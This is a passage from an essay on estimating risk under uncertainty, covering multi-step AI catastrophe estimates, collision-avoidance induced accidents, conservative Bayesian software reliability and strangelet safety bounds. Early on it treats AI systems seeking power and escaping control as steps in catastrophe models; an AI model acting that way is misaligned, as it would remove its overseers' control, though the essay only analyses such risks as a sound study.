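Commenters objected to averaging with the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 20%, and an insurer who set premiums for a 20% risk would break even over many such cases. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 2.5%. The essay's author pointed out that forecasters often use this mean to combine different people's predictions of the same event, and that it has done well in some comparisons. But the simulated products are possible values of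 the risk, each with its own chance of being right, so the overall probability has to be their ordinary mean, weighted by those chances.

The author replied that the whole distribution mattered more than any average. This reply has some merit, because a society that learned it was in a low-risk world would want different policies from one that learned it was in a high-risk world. But until a society learns which world it is in, the overall risk can still be substantial even if a low-risk world is likely.

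Another problem was that randomly drawing each answer from a different person broke up clusters of high answers. Someone who thinks alignment is hard, for example, may also expect AI systems to seek power and escape control. When the author instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the ordinary mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean of the odds rose to 2.3%.

### Six steps with and without a shared cause

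A simpler calculation separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a shared cause. Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, each with a 50% probability given the ones before it. The risk is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. (That it matches the essay's headline figure is a coincidence.)

Now suppose the analyst is much less sure about each step and thinks its probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the six uncertainties are independent, the possible results are:

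| Steps at 90% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |

The median risk has fallen from 1.6% to 0.07%, but the mean is still 1.6%. Independent uncertainty about the factors never changes the mean of their product, because that mean equals the product of the factors' means, here 0.5⁶. More than half of the mean comes from the last row, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of being right. An analyst who reports the median or a geometric mean in effect discards that row.

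If one unknown fact determines all six steps, they are either all at 10% or all at 90%. For example, alignment might turn out to be either much easier or much harder than researchers expect, with consequences for every later step. The mean is then

½ × 0.1⁶ + ½ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 26.6%,

about 17 times higher, although each step on its own is exactly as uncertain as before. A full link isn't necessary for a large effect. If there is only a one in four chance that the steps share a cause in this way, and they are otherwise independent, the mean is still about 7.8%.

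Widening the ranges can therefore lower the reported risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which average the analyst uses and how the uncertainties are connected. An analyst who sets every step to its pessimistic value doesn't have to make either choice, and gets 53%, the highest risk this model can produce when every step is between 10% and 90%.

The model may also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Critics of multi-step estimates, including the AI researcher Nate Soares, argue that disaster may be the default and that many things have to go right to prevent it. Suppose the same six uncertain steps are all necessary for *safety*. If they are independent, the mean chance of safety is 1.6%, so the risk of catastrophe is 98.4%. If they share a cause, the risk falls to about 73%, because the good outcomes tend to occur together.

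## Systems that remove some hazards and add others

The six-step estimates of AI risk include only catastrophes that AI would cause, but a new system may also prevent accidents that would have happened without it. An estimate of how dangerous the world will be once the system exists has to include both effects, and the same assumption can be pessimistic about one and optimistic about the other.

Besides removed and added hazards, there are *remaining hazards*, the accidents that would have happened anyway and still do. Let B be the number of accidents expected without the system, r the share of them that it removes, and A the number it adds. Then

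accidents with the system = (1 − r)B + A.

The system's *net risk* is A − rB, the change from B. Suppose a system prevents 80 of 100 yearly accidents and causes 10 new ones. The total is 30, the net risk is −70 and the added risk is 10. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system would compare 30 with 100, while an engineer looking for faults in it would study the 10 new accidents.

A more capable or more widely used system often prevents more accidents and also causes more, so increasing its capability or use can raise or lower the total. If r and A were separate inputs, the pessimistic values would be a low r and a high A.

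### Collisions caused by collision avoidance

Aviation researchers have estimated both the hazards removed and the hazards added by the collision-avoidance systems on airliners, known as ACAS or TCAS. The system exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, crews above 20,000 feet get a traffic warning 48 seconds before the closest approach and an instruction to climb or descend at 35 seconds. If both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate their instructions so that the crews move apart.

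Researchers simulate large numbers of encounters with and without the system. The *risk ratio* is the collision risk with it divided by the risk without it. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used 500,000 simulated encounters based on US radar data and divided the ratio into two parts. *Unresolved* near-collisions happen with or without the system, and *induced* ones happen only with it. Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, had made the same division for European airspace. All the figures below are percentages of the risk without the system:

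| Simulated encounters | Remaining | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, only one aircraft has the system | 9.2% | 13.7% | 22.9% |
| Europe, both have it | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| US, both have it and both crews respond | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| US, both have it but one crew ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

In both European cases, the system causes more collisions than it fails to prevent, but it still greatly reduces the total. When only one aircraft has it, the system prevents about 91 of every 100 collisions and causes about 14, for a net reduction of 77.

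A manoeuvre meant to prevent a collision can cause one if the other aircraft does something unexpected. When one crew ignores its instruction, near-collisions that the system fails to prevent become about four times as common. Those it causes become about 14 times as common, because the other crew manoeuvres on the assumption that both crews will follow their instructions.

Slow reactions have a similar effect. Arino and colleagues estimated that if every pilot responded in the standard way, the risk ratio would be 9.0%, including 3.7 percentage points of induced risk. If every pilot responded slowly, it would be 63.3%, including 33.7 points of induced risk. In recordings, real pilots reacted to only 31 of 56 instructions to change course up or down, and none of their reactions was close to the standard one. Later evidence suggested that pilots had become more likely to respond, but that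 their responses were no more accurate.

These figures assume that everything except the pilots works as intended. For the whole system, including its other possible failures, Arino and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 29.9% with 62.9% of aircraft equipped, of which 4.5 percentage points were induced. Equipping 70.1% of aircraft would lower the total to 24.2% but raise the induced part to 4.6 points, so a regulator who looked only at added risk would conclude that the extension made safety slightly worse.

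Earlier analyses were too optimistic despite their conservative assumptions. According to Arino and colleagues, the first comprehensive studies, in 1983 and 1985, were conservative but theoretical, and they suggested much better performance than the system, as then designed, would have achieved. Later simulations using real encounters gave very different results. The ratio also depends on the airspace. When one crew ignores its instructions, Espindle and colleagues report a ratio of 9.61% for US encounters but 20.2% for European ones, partly because European aircraft were more often climbing or descending.

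### Two safeguards that worked against each other

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working collision-avoidance systems. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minutes.

The aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for all the centre's airspace while his colleague rested. He was moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct phone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and repeatedly tried to phone him but could not get through.

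At 21:34:49 the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. A copilot in the Tupolev objected that the system was indicating a climb, but he was told that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew reported their descent while another aircraft was calling, and the controller did not take in the message. The two planes collided 43 seconds after his first instruction.

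Either safeguard would probably have worked alone. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed the collision-avoidance system accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if the collision-avoidance systems had not reacted. If that is right, Überlingen was an induced collision by Espindle and colleagues' definition.

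This resembles the two drivers who pass safely if both switch sides or neither does. On that night, it would have been safer if no crew had followed the system than if only one had, although an analyst might treat "no crew follows the system" as the pessimistic assumption. Adding the system to an existing safeguard created a new way to fail, because the controller did not know what instructions the system was giving the crews.

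The crews' written instructions also conflicted, and each crew was following the procedures it had trained in. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, and the manufacturer's guide called the collision-avoidance system a "backup" to air traffic control. The Boeing operator's manual drew on FAA guidance that investigators considered clear.

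Engineers already had a modification that would have triggered an instruction for the Boeing's crew to reverse direction. Eurocontrol's analysis found that complying with this instruction would have separated the aircraft. Improved reversal logic became part of version 7.1. European Union rules (2025) still require that version, or the newer ACAS Xa, on larger turbine-powered aeroplanes.

### Precautions that create hazards

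Version 7.1 also replaced an instruction that had created a new hazard. The previous version sometimes told pilots to adjust their vertical speed while continuing to climb or descend, so that they would stay closer to the altitudes air traffic control had assigned. Monitoring showed that an unexpectedly large number of pilots adjusted it in the wrong direction. The new version told them to level off instead.

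The case for this upgrade was strong, but it still added some hazards. Espindle and colleagues estimated that, in encounters where one crew ignores its instruction, the new version would prevent 187 near-collisions per billion flight hours that the old one would allow, but would cause 6.3 that the old one would have prevented.

A simpler example is the over-cooled tank of radioactive liquor, where operators shut down two of the four cooling coils. The Safety Directors Forum explains that an unused coil could have developed a leak and filled with radioactive liquor. If workers had then followed the written instruction for bringing the coil back into use, the liquor could have flowed out past the shielding. A periodic safety review found the problem, and the operator withdrew the instruction before anyone recorded an unusual dose rate. A tank designed with fewer coils would have had fewer idle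 coils that could leak.

Added hazards can also be routine. If analysts overestimate the risk of an accident, they may require more inspections in radioactive areas, so maintenance workers are sure to receive radiation doses in order to prevent an unlikely accident. The Forum adds that a complicated safety case can delay the dismantling of an old plant, leaving the original hazard in place longer. In both cases, a pessimistic estimate of one hazard leads to decisions that increase another.

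### When better systems get less checking

The harm a system causes depends partly on how much people rely on it, and they may rely on it more as it improves. Suppose an AI gets a share c of its tasks right, so its error rate is 1 − c. People leave a share c² of its work unchecked, and checking catches every error. The share of tasks with an uncaught error is then

H = c²(1 − c).

There is no harm at c = 0, because people check everything, and none at c = 1, because there are no errors. In between, the slope of H is 2c − 3c², which is zero at c = 2/3. That is the most harmful accuracy:

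| Accuracy | Work left unchecked | Error rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 66.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 14.8% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

An analyst who knew only that accuracy was between 50% and 95% would miss the maximum of H if they tested only those two values. They could get a valid upper bound by treating reliance and accuracy as separate inputs and taking the worst value of each. But with 90.3% of the work unchecked and half of that work wrong, H would be about 45%, three times the true maximum.

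The formula is illustrative, and there is no reason to think the unchecked share is c² in particular. If it were c¹⁰, harm would peak at an accuracy of about 91%. If people checked a fixed share of the work whatever its quality, better accuracy would always reduce harm. Whether better accuracy reduces harm therefore depends on how quickly checking declines as accuracy improves.

There is some experimental evidence that people put in less effort as the AI helping them improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications, and their own assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. This supports the idea that improving a system can increase harm, though one experiment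 on hiring cannot show where harm would peak in other tasks. Pilots who ignored almost half of their collision-avoidance instructions had the opposite problem, relying too little on a system that would have made them safer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply similar reasoning to the safety drivers who supervise self-driving cars during tests. They argue that better software most likely makes these drivers less able to step in, because they may pay less attention or trust the car too much to believe it needs their help. As an invented example, if the software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one in 100 of them, there is an accident every 100,000 miles. If the errors become ten times rarer but the driver misses one in five, there is an accident every 50,000 miles. Zhao and colleagues argue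 for the direction of this effect but do not measure it.

The argument also makes test records harder to interpret. If drivers take over less often, it could mean that the car is safer or that they are missing more dangerous situations. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to notice danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that a particular update can make the car worse even if the long-term trend is good.

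Cars with no driver at all avoid the problem of an inattentive one. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless trips, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They found no statistically significant increase in any of the 11 types of crash they studied. (How many miles it takes to support such claims for very rare accidents is a separate statistical problem.)

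These are net comparisons. If human drivers would have had 100 crashes and driverless cars have 15, all 15 could be crashes that humans would also have had, or ten of them could be new. Breaking the figures down by crash type shows that some crashes are new only if there are enough of them to raise the total for some type.

A hazard that a system adds can be visible in individual accidents even when it is not visible in accident totals. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a precaution, but a human driver who knew that someone was under the car would not have done it.

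### Flaws that attackers and defenders both look for

A tool that finds flaws in software can remove hazards by helping developers repair the flaws, and add hazards by helping criminals exploit them. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) modelled growing investment by both attackers and defenders, and found that it can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

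A simplified version shows why. Suppose each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders do not, which has probability x(1 − x). For a program with ten flaws, the chance that attackers have at least one to use is

1 − [1 − x(1 − x)]¹⁰.

This probability is about 39% at x = 5%, 94% at x = 50% and 9% at x = 99%. Attackers rarely find anything when both sides search very little, and defenders have repaired nearly everything when both search almost exhaustively. An analyst who assumed that the most powerful search tools were the most dangerous would overlook the higher risk in the middle of the range.

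The model has a large gap because it omits the time it takes to repair a flaw and install the repair. Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in a programming language that many websites run on. The language's developers release a repair, but attackers learn from the news where to look. If attackers with AI need three days to work out how to use the flaw, and a website's owner takes ten days to install the repair, the site is exposed for a week.

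In this imaginary case, AI helps remove a serious flaw but temporarily makes the danger from it more urgent. Whether AI reduces the total risk depends on how soon attackers would have found the flaw anyway, which is hard to know. Finding flaws faster helps defenders less if they can't also install fixes faster.

### Adding up catastrophic risk

Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, but it might also help to prevent others, such as pandemics. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from all other causes is 10%, and that AI-caused and other catastrophes are independent. The following figures are invented:

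| AI capability | Added risk from AI | Risk from other causes | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Middling | 8% | 8% | 15.4% |
| High | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |

Total risk is the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. For high capability it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%, and for middling capability it is 1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4%. High capability is the worst case for added risk, but middling capability is the worst case for total risk, because going from middling to high adds two percentage points of AI risk and removes seven points of other risk.

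The numbers here are invented, and different ones could make high capability worse on both measures, so the example does not show that high capability is safer in reality. Setting capability to its maximum gives an upper bound on total risk if added risk grows at least as fast as other risks shrink, but an analyst cannot simply assume that it does. Developers may also apply stronger safeguards to more capable models, which is another reason total risk might fall as capability rises. A more cautious analyst could combine the highest added risk with the highest risk from other causes. This gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19%, which is a valid bound for all three rows.

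The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction risk against economic growth instead of against other catastrophes. In his simplest model, society uses AI for T years and then stops. During that time, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly extinction risk δ. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should choose T to maximise

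e^(−δT) × (6 + gT).

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the wellbeing of the survivors, and the 6 assumes that people value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The best number of years to use AI is T = 1/δ − 6/g, or zero if that is negative. With 10% growth (g) and a yearly risk of 1% (δ), society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. Under one common assumption that makes extra consumption lose its value faster, society should stop after only four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%.

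The 33% figure is a reminder that a technology can have a positive net value, by the standards of a model, and still be extremely dangerous. The model also gives a strange answer to the question of which δ is pessimistic:

| Yearly extinction risk | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% |

A higher yearly risk leads to a lower total risk, because a society that knows about the danger uses the technology for less time or not at all. The worst combination is a high risk that people believe to be low. If society plans for a yearly risk of 0.5% and the true figure is 2%, the total risk over 140 years is about 94%. An analyst therefore needs separate inputs for the technology's actual danger and the danger its users perceive, just as with accuracy and reliance.

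Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. This can make even cautious people accept much larger risks, since extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 left instead would be indifferent to a one-off gamble with a 50% chance of death, if they valued every year equally and considered only their own life. This calculation leaves out other people and future generations, which is a large omission when the gamble risks human extinction.

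### Whether benefits should offset harm

A good objection to netting benefits against added harm is that the benefits may be speculative. A developer might be able to test whether a model helps people plan attacks, but have only a forecast that it will prevent pandemics. The developer also has an incentive to believe the forecast. An analyst can answer part of this objection by counting only the benefits that the evidence supports. If the evidence shows only that high capability cuts the risk from other causes to 8%, rather than 1%, the total in the earlier example is 1 − 0.90 × 0.92 = 17.2%.

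The objection is harder to answer when different people get the benefits and bear the harm. An airline that installs a collision-avoidance system exposes its own passengers to induced collisions, but they also get much of the protection. Arino and colleagues estimated that getting the system cut an aircraft's own risk by more than a factor of three, however many others already had it. Software flaws can separate the two groups more sharply. A large company may install a repair within hours, while a small hospital takes weeks. Discovering the flaw can then make the company safer and the hospital's patients less safe, even if the total number of attacks falls. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will also give added hazards more weight than removed ones, even when the totals are equal.

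But a rule that counted only the collisions a collision-avoidance system induces would favor having no system, even if the system prevented many more. On Arino and colleagues' estimate for the first stage of European equipment, removing the system would more than triple the risk of collision. Regulators can limit both total and added harm. International targets, as reported in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), limit the total risk ratio to 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one. Earlier safety objectives set separate limits for unresolved and induced collisions, so that a designer could not justify an unlimited number of new collisions by pointing to those prevented.

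## Limits argued from few observations or none

Researchers can test a collision-avoidance system on hundreds of thousands of simulated encounters. Many other systems have few or no useful observations, so a limit on the risk has to come from an expert's judgement, a short record of safe operation or an argument from physics. In each case, a small chance that the limit is wrong can affect the risk estimate more than the limit does.

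### Expert confidence without data

Suppose an expert is 95% confident that a reactor's shutdown software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and can say nothing more about it. Using 1 in 10,000 as the failure probability may look cautious, since the expert thinks the true figure is probably lower. But the remaining 5% of the expert's belief could concern software that fails every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, calculate the worst case by putting each part of the belief at the bad end of its range. The expected probability of failure is then

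0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%.

If y is the stated limit and x is the doubt about it, the worst case is (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy. A stricter limit hardly helps, since with 5% doubt even a limit of one in a million gives a worst case of about 5%. When the analyst takes the worst distribution that fits the expert's belief, extra doubt always raises the result, which is the opposite of dilution.

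If engineers are 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues had seen safety arguments that tried to get around the remaining doubt by treating a weaker limit as certain. In this example, a limit of 1 in 1,000 would still be ten times lower than the formula's result. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10,000.

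Similar reasoning came up in the early 1990s, when British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The original safety case required the plant's protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. According to Bishop and colleagues, some people then seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as the true value. For that to hold, their doubt about the 1 in 10,000 figure would have had to be below 0.1%. Extensive testing after licensing did support 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

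### What failure-free tests add

Even one successful test improves the worst case a lot, because software that always fails would have failed it. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%:

| Tests passed without failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
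| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

These figures come from *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete *prior*, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes before seeing the test results. Few experts can justify every detail of such a distribution, and the details matter a lot when the tests produce few failures or none. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst uses only statements that the expert can defend, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000". The analyst then considers every prior consistent with those statements, updates each one with the test results, and reports the worst answer.

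The figures in the table level off at 0.05%. More tests cannot lower them further, because the expert has not said how likely the software is to be better than that. If the expert also thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has no faults, the worst case after 1,000 clean tests falls to 0.019%. If that chance is 90%, it falls to about 0.003%. The test results are the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the expert's belief that the software may have no faults.

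Prior beliefs matter just as much for self-driving cars. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A standard statistical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Because the stronger belief removes about 400 million miles of driving from the requirement, it needs its own evidence, such as a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately.

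### Different questions have different worst priors

The method gives a worst case for one question at a time. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a system is so close to perfect that its failure rate is practically zero, and the system then passes 10,000 independent trials. The analyst has not said what the failure rate would be in the other 10% of cases. The answers to three reasonable questions depend on where the analyst places that doubt:

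| Failure rate if the system is not near-perfect | Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Expected failures per million trials | Chance of a failure in the next 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 in 100,000 | 90.9% | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 7.2 in 100,000 | 94.9% | 3.7 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.1% | 3.9 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9995% | 0.005 | 0.0005% |

For the first question, the worst place is just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The confidence is then

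0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 90.9%.

The expected failure rate is highest when the prior puts its remaining probability close to 1 in 10,000. A system with that rate still has a 37% chance of passing all the trials, and it fails ten times as often as one at 1 in 100,000. An analyst who used this prior to calculate confidence in the limit would report 96.1% when only 90.9% is justified.

The last row gives by far the most reassuring answers, even though its assumption looks the most pessimistic. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the clean record practically rules out that failure rate.

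Zhao and colleagues warn that there is "no universal" worst-case prior, and that using the wrong one always errs towards optimism. This follows by definition, since the right prior for a question is the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call this kind of conservatism "relative, not absolute". It depends on the question, the observations, the expert's justified beliefs and the statistical model of how failures occur.

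### Records from other conditions

Operators often want to reuse a safety record after something has changed. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, a self-driving car has completed 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver there. The company then moves the car to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe there, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

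That last figure is more than the first city required. The assessor began there with 90% confidence that the car met a very strict target, but for the second city has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse than in the first. A much longer clean record in the first city can even weaken the case for the second, because the best explanation for such a record is that the car is almost perfect in the first city, which makes it more plausible that the car is worse in the second.

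Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Their assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 summer ones. Adding them to 200 clean summer scenarios raised the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. The gain levelled off as more winter scenarios were added, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether winter and summer are comparable.

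Successful tests can mislead even if nothing changes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let an assessor doubt that the tests are independent. A long run of successes could then mean that the software is good, that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. They found that more successes can eventually *reduce* the assessor's confidence, unless the assessor thinks the software might be perfect.

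Even then, the assessor may never become certain. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure that the software is perfect and sees a 10% chance that successes and failures tend to cluster. In the worst case, clustering means that every test repeats the result of the first. An unlimited number of clean tests would leave only these two explanations, so tests of this kind cannot raise confidence in perfection above 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%.

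Records that don't show how a system failed can also make an assessor overconfident. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether the records separate the two kinds of failure, but after a single failure it can matter greatly. In one case, an assessor who knew which kind had occurred needed about 1,000 times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who knew only that something had failed. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes was enough. This is because a good monitor might almost never make a certain kind of mistake, in which case a single mistake of that kind is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. Their remedy is to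 repeat the calculation for every combination of failures that the records allow and use the lowest confidence.

### The Moon as a failure-free test

Some arguments from physics appear to avoid the need for a prior, because similar events have already happened many times in nature. The best-known examples concern the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, some people feared that it could produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable enough, negatively charged strangelet might absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

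Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that heavy-ion collisions at RHIC would not destroy the Earth. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk. Their revised figures for ten years of operation ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how they assumed strangelets would form. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to obtain a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

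Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that these limits were not small for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. With a world population of 6 billion, a risk of 1 in 50 million means 120 expected deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means 60,000. Kent stressed that these were limits, not estimates, and that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. But anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit. He thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

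Kent also compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group of people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the world's population would require a yearly risk of catastrophe far below 1 in 10¹⁵. The comparison counts only people alive at the time and leaves out the benefits of the research, a criticism Kent accepted as partly fair.

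The physicists' early descriptions of their results were too reassuring. Kent reports that Busza and colleagues at first wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after he criticised it, and refined their calculations to lower the limit by a factor of ten. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk was 1 in 50 million for every ten years of running, so if the risk equalled that limit, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one.

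In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how such a mistake could arise. Suppose RHIC is expected to produce p dangerous strangelets, and cosmic rays have had K times as many chances to produce one on the Moon. The chance that the Moon survives is then e^(−Kp). In the most cautious of the revised calculations, K is about 100,000. If a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if p is 1 in 100,000, the Moon has a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. The usual 95% confidence requires Kp to be about 3, which gives a limit of 3 in 100,000, or 180,000 expected deaths.

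### Strangelets that the Moon would survive

The calculation also assumes that a strangelet made on the Moon would be as dangerous as one made in the collider, but Dar and colleagues explain why it might not be. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest when it forms. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so a strangelet formed there would keep moving at nearly the speed of light. It would probably break up in the many collisions needed to slow it down.

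Let s be the chance that a strangelet survives until it is slow enough to start the runaway reaction, and let N be the number of collisions that could produce one. The Moon's survival then limits the risk at the collider to roughly

(N at collider / N on Moon) × (s at collider / s on Moon).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Moon has had 100 million times as many collisions as the collider will produce. If strangelets survive equally well in both places, the limit on the risk is 1 in 100 million. But if a fast strangelet on the Moon has to get through 20 collisions, with a 50% chance of surviving each, only about one in a million survives. If the slow strangelets in the collider always survive, the limit rises to about 1%.

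A property that makes a strangelet more dangerous can either strengthen or weaken the evidence from the Moon. Toughness makes a strangelet more dangerous but strengthens the evidence, because a tough one would have destroyed the Moon too. An analyst who cautiously assumed the toughest possible strangelet would therefore get the lowest limit on the risk. The worst case is a strangelet just tough enough to survive at low speed. Being produced almost at rest, by contrast, makes a strangelet more dangerous at the collider and weakens the evidence.

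Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some strangelets from those collisions would be slow, and would destroy stars if they fell into them. This removes the problem of speed, but the test only detects strangelets that last long enough to reach a star. It would miss one that lasted only long enough to start a reaction beside the collider. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, an earlier paper by Kent, concludes that observations alone cannot establish any limit, because every limit also needs assumptions about how strangelets behave.

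Busza and colleagues accept that a series of specially crafted assumptions could evade their limits, but they consider those assumptions physically unmotivated. They add that evading a limit does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a gap in the evidence as evidence of danger. But it depends on a theoretical judgment about which strangelets are plausible, so the case for safety no longer rests only on the Moon's survival.

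The theoretical case later became stronger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written for the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, reports that data from RHIC counted strongly against the proposed mechanisms for making strangelets. It adds that production should become less likely as collision energy rises. The more powerful machine was therefore not the worst case for strangelets.

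### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers find it convincing and think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, they think the chance of a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

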